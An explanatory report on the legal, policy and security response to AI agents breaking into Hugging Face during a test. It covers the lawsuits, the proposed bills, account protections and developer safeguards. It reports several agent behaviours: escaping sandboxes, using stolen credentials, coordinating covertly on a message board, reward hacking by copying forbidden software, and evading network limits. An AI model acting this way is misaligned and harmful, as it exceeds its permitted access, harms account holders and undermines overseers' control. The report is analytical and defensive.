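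LASST claims that OpenAI violated the CDAFA, the same California law that Amazon used. Only the owner or lessee of an affected computer can sue under that law, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices, so a violation of another law can be grounds for a suit.

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST argues that it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association continue a suit against an insurer on similar grounds. The association had spent staff time, apart from its work on the suit, responding to a policy that threatened its existing mission.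 LASST has a plausible argument if it can show the same, without counting money it spent preparing this lawsuit.

The argument about knowledge is more doubtful. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points out that OpenAI switched off cyber safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

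Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. If a court treated their reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge, LASST would have a strong case. But legally a tool can't know anything, so the Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool counts against LASST on this point. A California court doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of a California statute, though it may find the reasoning persuasive.

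Wilful blindness is also difficult to prove. Under federal law, it means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert, so letting the run continue seems more like poor judgement than deliberate avoidance. Internal messages could be evidence of wilful blindness if they show that someone expected agents to attack outsiders and chose not to check.

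The CDAFA helps LASST on access because it covers a person who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission, so LASST need not prove that OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face. LASST can also argue that OpenAI's practices were unfair even if they weren't hacking. It says they made outsiders bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. The unfairness argument may be LASST's best, because it depends less on what any employee knew about Hugging Face.

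LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. The ban on knowing access might achieve little by itself, since OpenAI did not know where its agents were until after the attack. The ban on unfair practices could achieve more if the court specified how OpenAI must change its tests.

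The court would also need reason to think that the harm might recur. To show this, LASST cites the RubyGems and Australian incidents, which came to light after July. OpenAI replied that it had taken a series of actions in response to Hugging Face and that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own. News coverage has reported no ruling in the case.

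Other groups have since used the same route. On 12 November, several non-profits sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. That request is far larger than LASST's and relies heavily on possible future disasters.

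Government lawyers have been more cautious about the break-in. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to it, including evidence about other people's accounts that the agents had used. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter did not charge OpenAI with a violation, but the records it covers could show what OpenAI's employees knew while the agents were running.

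## Which new rules are proposed, and would they reach a group of agents?

Several bills in the US Congress would make it easier to hold a company responsible for what its own agents do, as in case 3. They would do much less for the victim in case 4, where agents of different companies cause harm together. As of 9 November 2026, the US still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

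### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, which now requires proof that someone intended the access. According to MeriTalk, the bill sets one test for agents' operators and another for their developers.

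An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Courts normally look for recklessness in a person's mind, but accounts of the bill differ on whose recklessness counts. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), instead describes an operator who knows that its agent will recklessly cause the damage, which is much harder to prove.

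Suppose the manager in case 3 gives her agents open internet access to look for phone numbers, although an earlier batch had used a stray password. Under the rule as Hawley describes it, she would probably be liable, because she ignored a serious risk she knew about. If the rule requires her to know that the agents will do damage, she would probably not be liable. If it requires only that she knew she was running agents, she could be liable even the first time, when she had no reason to worry. Hawley's version seems the fairest.

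The bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Nobody would have to prove that the developer intended a break-in. Had the bill been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing what its agents could do, because it was measuring their hacking ability at the time. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, given that its sandboxes shared a software store and it let a test continue after an alert. Prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI for the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

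Hawley says the bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". "Reason to know" is close to the civil standard of carelessness, a low bar for a prison sentence. An executive might have reason to know that her company's models can hack, but have no say in how engineers run a particular test. It would be fairer to reserve prison for people who knew of the danger and ignored it.

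The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This could help account holders whose losses are below the CFAA's usual $5,000 threshold for a private claim, though an order to stop would not compensate them.

The bill does little for case 4. Nobody hacked the shopper whose details three companies' agents merged, so a bill based on hacking law would not cover her complaint. MeriTalk's account of the bill also mentions no rule for harm that several companies' agents cause together, which would matter even if one of the agents had used a stolen password. A court would presumably examine each developer's safeguards separately, and each set could be reasonable even if the agents were dangerous together.

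RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary that opposes the bill, describes it as unlikely to advance so late in this Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the Congress ends in January 2027, so the senators might have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals would change civil liability more broadly. The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue and has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability and unconscionable limits on liability. The section on limits matters to small operators because Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate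 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Logs, identity and a rule for dividing the loss

Srinivasan argues that current rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. When agents choose their own helpers, the company that deployed the first agent may not know which others helped. She wants lawmakers to require a log entry for every handoff between agents and a standard way to verify who developed each agent, and to set a rule for dividing liability among developers.

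The bills in Congress on agent identity are weaker than what she proposes. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct the standards body NIST to write guidance on finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, and monitoring it, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*. NIST would have a year to write the guidance. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

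Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill would also stop large platforms from simply excluding agents their users had authorised, the issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The firm adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

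Rules like these would work best for agents that operate openly. In case 3, a company could use an inventory to see which of its own agents were running, but the inventory would not make an agent with a stranger's password identify itself. In case 4, the shopper could at least use verified identities to learn which companies to ask about her data.

Srinivasan suggests three options for dividing liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. These options could apply to the case of the doctor whose mailbox an agent entered to find job candidates' phone numbers. Company X's agent had asked for a search of public pages, Company Y's agent passed on a leaked password, and Company Z's agent used it.

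Under the presumption, the doctor could begin with a claim against X, and X would have to show that the fault lay elsewhere. A log of its instruction to search only public pages would be good evidence. Without one, X might have to pay for what Y's and Z's agents did, so the presumption would give companies a strong reason to keep logs. Starting with X is also reasonable because its agent brought in outside help. But Srinivasan does not say what should happen once X rebuts the presumption, and the doctor might then have to start again with claims against Y and Z.

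Some groups have no coordinator, such as the shopping, retail and delivery agents in case 4, which exchange details without assigning work to each other. OpenAI's agents did delegate, but they had several coordinators during the main attack. All those agents belonged to one company, so a court would not need to choose between developers. In a similar group with several owners, joint and several liability would work better than the presumption because it does not depend on finding a leader. The victim would still have to show which companies were at fault.

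### Judging people by how their agents behaved

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. How strongly the system pursued a goal would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. To divide the blame, the court would map how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another. The AI would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang compare the idea to Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but their masters could be liable for deals the slaves made, depending on what the masters had authorised.

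In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches several other agents, called ScraperBots, that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. A court that used operational agency could still ask what CreatorBot was designed to pursue, whether it could predict the copying, and what limits its developer had given it.

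In case 3, this approach would be most useful for assessing negligence. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and had switched off the usual cyber filters for the test. These were human decisions, so they are good evidence of whether the company took enough care.

The approach is riskier in a criminal trial, because a court that treated an agent's goal as the company's intent could punish people for a break-in they neither wanted nor knew about.

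A map of who influenced whom could be useful in case 4, where small acts combine to cause the harm. But a court could not draw a reliable map without records of what passed between the agents, so the proposal depends on the kind of logs that Srinivasan wants.

### Compulsory insurance

A finding of liability does not help a victim if the company has no money. One possible answer is compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. The owner of a nuclear power plant must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute towards the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor. For the most serious accidents, the Act can also require operators to give up certain defences, so that victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, it limits the total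 that the industry has to pay.

A similar system for AI might require 20 developers each to carry $50 million of insurance and to promise up to $10 million more if one developer's agents caused a loss above $50 million. If one company's agents caused $200 million of damage, its insurer would pay the first $50 million, and each of the 20 developers would pay $7.5 million toward the remaining $150 million. Victims in case 3 would be paid even if the company responsible went bankrupt, and every developer would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safeguards.

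The system could be even more useful in case 4, because a shared fund could compensate the victim before the companies argue about their shares. This would only work if a rule let her claim without proving which agent caused the harm.

The comparison with nuclear power is weak in other ways. Regulators know where every reactor is and who owns it, whereas anyone can run an agent. Insurers also need a history of losses to set prices, and the history for agents is short. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an early case in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. That loss is easy to measure, but the harm from thousands of copied messages is much harder to value. A limit on liability could also leave victims or taxpayers to cover the largest losses.

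### The shutdown bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is mainly about stopping agents, not compensating victims. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it on 23 July. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026). In August Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

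The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from producing output, and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

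After an incident, the department could order a company to take steps proportionate to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the July break-in, even though it looks designed for such an event. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applied.

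OpenAI could also argue that the bill did not apply to the research model behind most of the agents in the attack, because the access and revenue conditions both refer to "such technology" and OpenAI had never sold that model. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions each year, as the bill would require, but Congress would do better to close both gaps before passing the bill.

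The RubyGems incident fits the bill's definition better because it happened during training, which is not obviously a test. If the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, the definition would require no minimum amount of damage. Another part covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, which copying emails would rarely do.

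The reporting duty might not help victims directly. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the bill had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. But that report would have gone to the US government, and the bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws. The bill requires companies to notify a system's operators and users after a shutdown order, but not the people whose accounts the agents entered.

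Semafor doubts that a switch would always work, because advanced models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable it. The July break-in suggests a more ordinary problem, which is that a company may not know when to use the switch. The attack weakened as soon as a large share of the agents stopped running, but OpenAI did not know about it for days.

Case 4 would usually fall outside the bill, because each agent might be doing roughly what its owner asked. If a mixed group of agents got out of control, the department would have to identify each company and issue it a separate order. Smaller companies with agents in the group might not be covered.

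### Independent investigation as a legal duty

A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems can largely decide what outsiders may examine, as OpenAI could after the July break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, and would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve its model and records.

Other proposals would give outsiders access to AI companies before anything goes wrong. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, recommended requiring outside evaluators to work inside AI companies during development, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also wanted companies to keep records of their agents' reasoning. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports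 that a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits of large developers. An audit might find that a company cannot detect agents sharing passwords, but it would not establish whose passwords the agents had used.

Lawmakers could create an AI investigation body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board looks for the cause without deciding who should pay, and claimants generally cannot use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This makes companies less reluctant to cooperate. An AI body would be particularly useful in case 4 because it could collect records from every company involved, which a victim could rarely afford to do.

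AI companies could object that an investigation might reveal trade secrets or teach others how to attack. An investigator could leave such details out of the public report and still explain what went wrong. Chris Painter of METR, the research group that helped investigate the July break-in, told the senators that wider disclosure of such incidents could help others learn from them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

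### The case against new rules

Existing law may be enough. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both make AI companies answer for harm. He praised the common law's ability to adapt to new situations. Courts have begun to adapt it. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over an AI chatbot proceed, according to Dickinson Wright.

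Ohm nevertheless urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers and acknowledged that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws. The common law also develops slowly, one lawsuit at a time. Existing law therefore seems adequate for many claims against a careless company, but not for claims over copied data or for harm spread across several companies.

Opponents also fear that liability would slow useful work. RedState predicts a "chilling effect" on American companies competing with China, and several Republican senators at the hearing also stressed that competition. The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and President Trump called the pledge that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it as unenforceable.

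RedState compares Hawley's bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison fits case 1, in which a fraudster chooses to misuse someone else's product, but not case 3, in which there is no criminal and the company's own agents caused the harm.

The argument about useful work is stronger when applied to safety testing. If developers can go to prison over what agents do in a safety test, some may run fewer tests and release models whose dangers they have not measured. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting companies that isolate their tests properly and report escapes quickly. Exempting all testing would go too far, because the law would then not cover the most serious break-in so far, which happened during a test.

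Liability can also fall on people who could not have prevented the harm, such as a shop whose contract makes it pay for a rented agent's mistakes. This is a good reason to tie an operator's liability to risks it knew about and could control, such as those created by the accounts it connected, but a much weaker reason to spare the developer.

The hardest objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Their makers cannot shut down these copies, and users can remove the safety limits. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect.

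The makers of open models decide what to release, so a law could require them to test each model for hacking ability first and withhold any that is too dangerous. Once a model is released, liability would have to fall mainly on whoever runs the copies. This would work for an ordinary business but not for an anonymous criminal. A US law may also have little effect on a developer abroad. CyberCartel reportedly used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI alongside Claude and Grok, so a rule might cover only part of such a group even if all American developers obeyed it.

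## How can services and account holders protect accounts against many agents at once?

The best way for a service to protect accounts against a large group of agents is to stop accepting passwords, because a leaked password is then useless no matter how many agents try it. Limits on individual visitors are much weaker, since each agent can stay within them. The service also has to protect tokens and account recovery, which can let an intruder in without a password.

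### Why limits on each visitor fail

Suppose a service allows 10 login attempts an hour from each internet address. (The figures are invented.) A criminal has a list of leaked passwords, each for a different account, and divides it among 1,000 agents with separate addresses. Together the agents can make 240,000 attempts a day without any address exceeding the limit. If 0.5% of the passwords still work, the agents get into 1,200 accounts on the first day.

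Limits on failed attempts per account don't help here either. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, generally allow no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. That stops someone from repeatedly guessing the password to one account, but in the example each account receives only one attempt.

The service could halve its limit to five attempts an hour, and the criminal could then add another 1,000 agents. Changing what a password can open has a more lasting effect:

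| Login rule | Accounts entered in a day |
|---|---:|
| A password is enough | 1,200 |
| 90% of accounts also need a second proof of identity, which the agents lack | 120 |
| No account accepts a password | 0 |

The zero covers only break-ins that use leaked passwords.

Real attackers keep their request rate low. Lyons and Gao (2024), in *Defend Against Account Abuse in Financial Services*, describe an attack on a North American bank that began at an average of one login request every two seconds, a rate at which attackers could try about 43,000 passwords a day. Lyons and Gao work for Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, so the rate they report is more useful than their claims about Akamai's product.

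### Second proofs and passkeys

The most familiar second proof is a six-digit code from a phone. Even a large group of agents would struggle to guess it, because NIST's limit of 100 guesses per account gives them about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. In the example, 1,080 accounts have a working leaked password and a second proof. If the agents used all their guesses on every account, they would have about a 1 in 10 chance of getting into even one.

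They could still lock 1,080 owners out of their accounts, because NIST's rule disables a login method after too many failures. NIST lets services reduce this risk with longer waits between attempts or a test for bots. Such tests may be getting weaker. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* reports that an OpenAI employee posted a video of GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a game based on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The game is not a real login page, but a service would still be unwise to depend on puzzles.

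Phishing is a more serious weakness of codes. A criminal tricks someone into typing a password and code into a fake site, and an agent can then enter both at the real site before the code expires. NIST does not count one-time codes as phishing-resistant, and at the middle of its three security levels, a service must offer at least one login method that is.

A passkey is one such method. The user's device holds a secret key and the service holds a matching public key. At each login, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the secret key, and the service checks the signature. The device signs only for the site where the user created the passkey, so a fake site can't get a signature that works on the real one. A thief who copies the public keys from the service's database can't log in with them.

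NIST (2024) considers passkeys phishing-resistant when services implement them correctly. Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account, which makes a lost phone easier to replace but also makes the cloud account a target. NIST does not allow synchronised passkeys at its highest assurance level, where the secret key must never leave its hardware. For most people, a synchronised passkey is still much safer than a password.

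The case for passkeys rests mainly on how they work, because NIST's guidelines set requirements and do not measure how many takeovers passkeys prevent. Passkeys also protect an account less if the service still accepts the old password alone, since agents can use that instead.

### Tokens that expire and open less

A group can share a stolen token as easily as a password, so a service should limit how long tokens work. NIST recommends that login sessions last at most 30 days at its lowest assurance level and 24 hours at the middle level, where they should also end after an hour of inactivity. If an agent copied a session token at login, a 24-hour limit would give the group one-thirtieth as much time to use it as a 30-day limit.

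Even a short-lived token may last long enough for an agent to copy a mailbox, so each token should also give access to as little as possible. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes extensions to the OAuth standard that restrict a token to one service and attach detailed permissions to it, so a token for someone's calendar can be issued without access to their email.

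A service can also tie a token to a secret key and require the software to prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token. If one agent posted such a token on a message board, the others couldn't use it without the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, concludes that this technique can reduce many kinds of token theft. The technique offers much less protection if the intruder controls the owner's computer, because the key is there too.

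### Finding exposed credentials first

NIST warns in its post that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A service can search public pages for text in the format of its own tokens, cancel any that still work and tell the owners. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and cancelling those credentials earlier would have kept the agents from using them.

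The search has to run continuously, because a weekly one would be far too slow. Google's threat researchers observed a presumed attacker who used a group of agents to plan, build and start a mass credential theft campaign in under six hours, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. NIST requires services to disable compromised login methods promptly and recommends that they set a deadline, but lets them choose how long it is. It considers leaving a compromised method active usually worse than disabling a sound one by mistake.

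Leaked passwords are harder to recognise because they have no standard format, so a service has to compare them with known leaks. It cannot check against leaks that criminals have kept to themselves. *AdaptAuth* (2025) mentions a system that checks a person's login details against 4 billion stolen passwords on a Google server, without either side seeing the other's data. That figure is the size of the list, not the number of takeovers prevented. If such checks led owners to replace half the working passwords in the example, the agents would enter 600 accounts instead of 1,200.

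### Looking at many accounts together

The attack in the example is easy to see in the service's daily total of failed logins. The agents add 238,800, so if the service normally records 20,000 (also an invented figure), the total is almost 13 times as high as usual. The service could then ask for a second proof of identity whenever someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. It would not need to work out which visitors were agents, though it would inconvenience some account owners with new phones.

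Totals of login attempts are less useful when agents spread the attempts over many websites, because each site receives only a few. Wang and Reiter (2019), in *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts*, propose that websites compare suspicious logins for the same person without revealing her passwords to one another. Their method tries to distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes, such as entering the right password at the wrong site. They calculate that even a deployment with little infrastructure could handle the combined logins of US airlines, hotels, retailers and consumer banks. But they estimated the method's accuracy with a mathematical model, so it could be less accurate in practice. It also requires competing companies to cooperate.

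Services should keep monitoring accounts after login. One customer downloading an entire mailbox may look normal, but 50 customers starting to do so within the same ten minutes looks suspicious. NIST suggests that services monitor the speed and timing of activity, the device and the location, and ask for a new login or end the session when something looks wrong. This means collecting more data about honest customers, and NIST requires services to assess the privacy risk.

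Normal behaviour will also become harder to define. Fraud models based on human habits become ineffective when agents start the transactions, according to an International Monetary Fund paper cited in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*. A customer's shopping agent might work at 3 a.m. from a rented server, just as a thief's agent might.

### Account recovery

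A strong login achieves little if an intruder can claim to have lost it. At the middle security level, NIST requires one of the following before a service restores access:

- two recovery codes obtained in different ways
- one recovery code and a login method already linked to the account
- a repeat of the identity check from when the account was set up

The service must also notify the account owner of every recovery. NIST permits other recovery methods, such as a conversation with support staff, but only if the service has analysed and documented the risk. A service that lets an AI assistant handle recovery should meet at least the same standard.

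When Meta's assistant linked Instagram accounts to hackers' email addresses, a code sent to the new address would have proved only that the hackers controlled it. The service needs to check for something the owner had before the request, such as a passkey or a saved recovery code. Ordinary software should do this check, so that nobody can persuade the assistant to skip it.

Even a small error rate can lose many accounts when many agents request account recovery. Suppose an assistant wrongly approves one request in 1,000, and 1,000 agents each make 10 requests a day. The service would hand over about 10 accounts a day. It could limit the damage by capping total recoveries and adding a waiting period in which the owner could object.

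Strict recovery can hurt owners too. Communications of the ACM describes Andrew Lock, who needed about a month to get back into his Facebook account after someone took it over. He found Facebook's warning in his spam folder, but the link for disputing the change had expired. Facebook eventually accepted a photo of his identity document beside a note explaining the problem, and let him in without his second proof. An impostor with a convincing photo might get in the same way. A dispute link that lasted as long as the waiting period would help owners without making recovery easier for impostors.

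### When the owner has sent the agent

Many people give an agent their password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, calls this credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. When the agent logs in, the service may be unable to tell it from the owner or from an intruder's agent with the same password. To stop the agent later, the owner has to change the password everywhere she uses it.

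A user could give an agent a separate permission that the service can check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a token that names both the user and the agent, so the service can confirm that the user authorised that agent and record what it did. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), users should be able to see which data an agent can reach, what it may do and for how long, and to cancel its permission without closing their accounts.

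For example, a woman might let an agent pay one electricity bill of up to $120 before Friday. If another agent stole the permission, it could not read her messages or pay someone else. Current tools often grant permissions less precisely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a standard permission to read files does not specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them, or that access ends when the task does.

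Permission becomes harder to control when an agent passes work to others. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews two research designs that could help. In one, an intermediary makes requests for the agent without showing it a reusable credential, so the agent has no password or token to share with other agents. In the other, a user can cancel one link in a chain of agents, which removes access for agents that relied on that link but not for any with a separate valid permission.

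Separate permissions work best alongside passkeys, which make it much harder for an intruder's agent to pose as the owner. The permissions can't stop an outsider from hijacking an agent with genuine access, but they limit what the hijacker can reach. Asking the owner to confirm risky actions adds protection, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking.

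In October 2026, NIST published ten principles under which every agent would have its own identity and only minimal, temporary, revocable access. NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In an August post, NIST described work on linking a consumer agent's login to its user's identity as still at an early stage. Until that work is finished, a service that blocks every agent may encourage customers to share their passwords.

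### What can an account holder do now?

An account holder can add a passkey wherever a service offers one, and turn off password login if the service allows it. For other accounts, she can use a different password for each and turn on two-factor authentication. She should keep recovery codes offline and her contact details up to date, so that warnings reach her. She should also cancel old tokens and app connections, and replace any credential that has appeared in public. If an agent needs access, she should give it limited permissions of its own where the service allows this, and avoid giving it her password.

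Only the service can end password login for all accounts, make its tokens expire sooner, watch for attacks across accounts and decide what its support assistant may change. Its choices also affect careful users, because a friend's account that holds their messages could be one of the 120 that the agents still enter in the example.

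## How can those who build and run agents prevent harmful coordination?

The companies that build and run agents can stop a harmful group of agents before it reaches anyone's account. The most dependable measures are limiting what each agent can access and giving staff a way to stop many agents at once, because both work whatever the agents are trying to do. Better tasks and training should make harmful coordination rarer, but nobody has shown that they prevent it.

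The plan of action in OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed example. A second escape in September tested parts of the plan.

### Give agents tasks they can finish honestly

Agents are more likely to try forbidden methods when the permitted ones cannot work. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files on Google Drive even though the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to finish, and tried to break into the internal software store because it was one of the few tools it could reach.

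A company can remove tasks that no model has solved from its tests. Nearly all the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so without those tasks, far fewer agents would probably have had a reason to look for help. But some of these tasks may be solvable but very hard, and a test that leaves them out can't show when a model becomes able to solve them. A company could instead keep the tasks and limit how long agents work on them, but it would then learn less about what a persistent agent can do.

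OpenAI says that technical faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Its plan includes training models to be more honest about their failures, which could help an agent admit that it is stuck. But the plan has no step for finding and removing impossible tasks, which is surprising given how much they contributed to the break-in.

### Stop rewarding the wrong behaviour

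Training can teach agents to break rules if the scoring system rewards it. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the July break-in.

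OpenAI plans to discourage unsafe behaviour more consistently during training and to add examples of harm to outsiders. It also plans to train agents to resist bad influence from messages sent through unverified channels. Account holders would benefit most if agents learned that finding a password doesn't give them permission to use it, even if another agent recommends using it.

There is some evidence that newer models can behave much better. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 was also more likely to suspect it was being tested, and OpenAI's August plan gave no results for its own changes.

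Stricter training could also make agents less useful, because users often want them to find shortcuts. An agent should be able to look for a free public copy of an expensive report, but it should not use a stranger's password to get one. OpenAI acknowledges that this boundary is difficult to draw during training.

Even so, researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

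### Limit the channels between agents

Banning communication between agents would hinder useful work, which often requires them to share information. OpenAI trains its models to divide a job among a small number of helper agents, which exchange information through an official tool. If checking an invoice takes one minute, one agent would need ten hours to check 600 invoices. Ten agents could finish in one hour, but only if they know which invoices the others have taken. Communication can also make agents safer, as when the agent Doug warned Mira about a suspicious request.

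A better approach is to keep a channel that staff can inspect, and to remove shared places where agents can write but don't need to. This is hard because almost any service that many agents use can become a channel. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential and replaced its software store in early July, agents had a new message board within days, because they could still leave traces that other agents could see.

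OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment. That was more effective, but agents need software to do their work. A company could instead give each agent its own fixed copy of approved software, though this would require more storage and regular updates.

By November, OpenAI was having teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This test is sensible because it checks whether agents can communicate in practice, not only whether the official tool for doing so is off. But OpenAI runs the test on its own systems, so outsiders depend on the company to report failures.

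### Limit access to the outside

An agent with no direct internet connection may still get online through another system that has one. OpenAI's plan therefore sets separate network limits for each sandbox and for the larger group of computers that contains it.

The two barriers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap that agents can find. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that both barriers have one is 1 in 10,000. If the same mistake opens both, the chance stays close to 1 in 100, so the second barrier adds very little protection.

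On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the network limits and reached a public chatbot. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. The company added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should have prevented the incident had it been in place.

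By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It reported that it had restructured its research systems to cut entire groups of computers off from the internet. The company accepts that its stricter requirements slow the release of new models.

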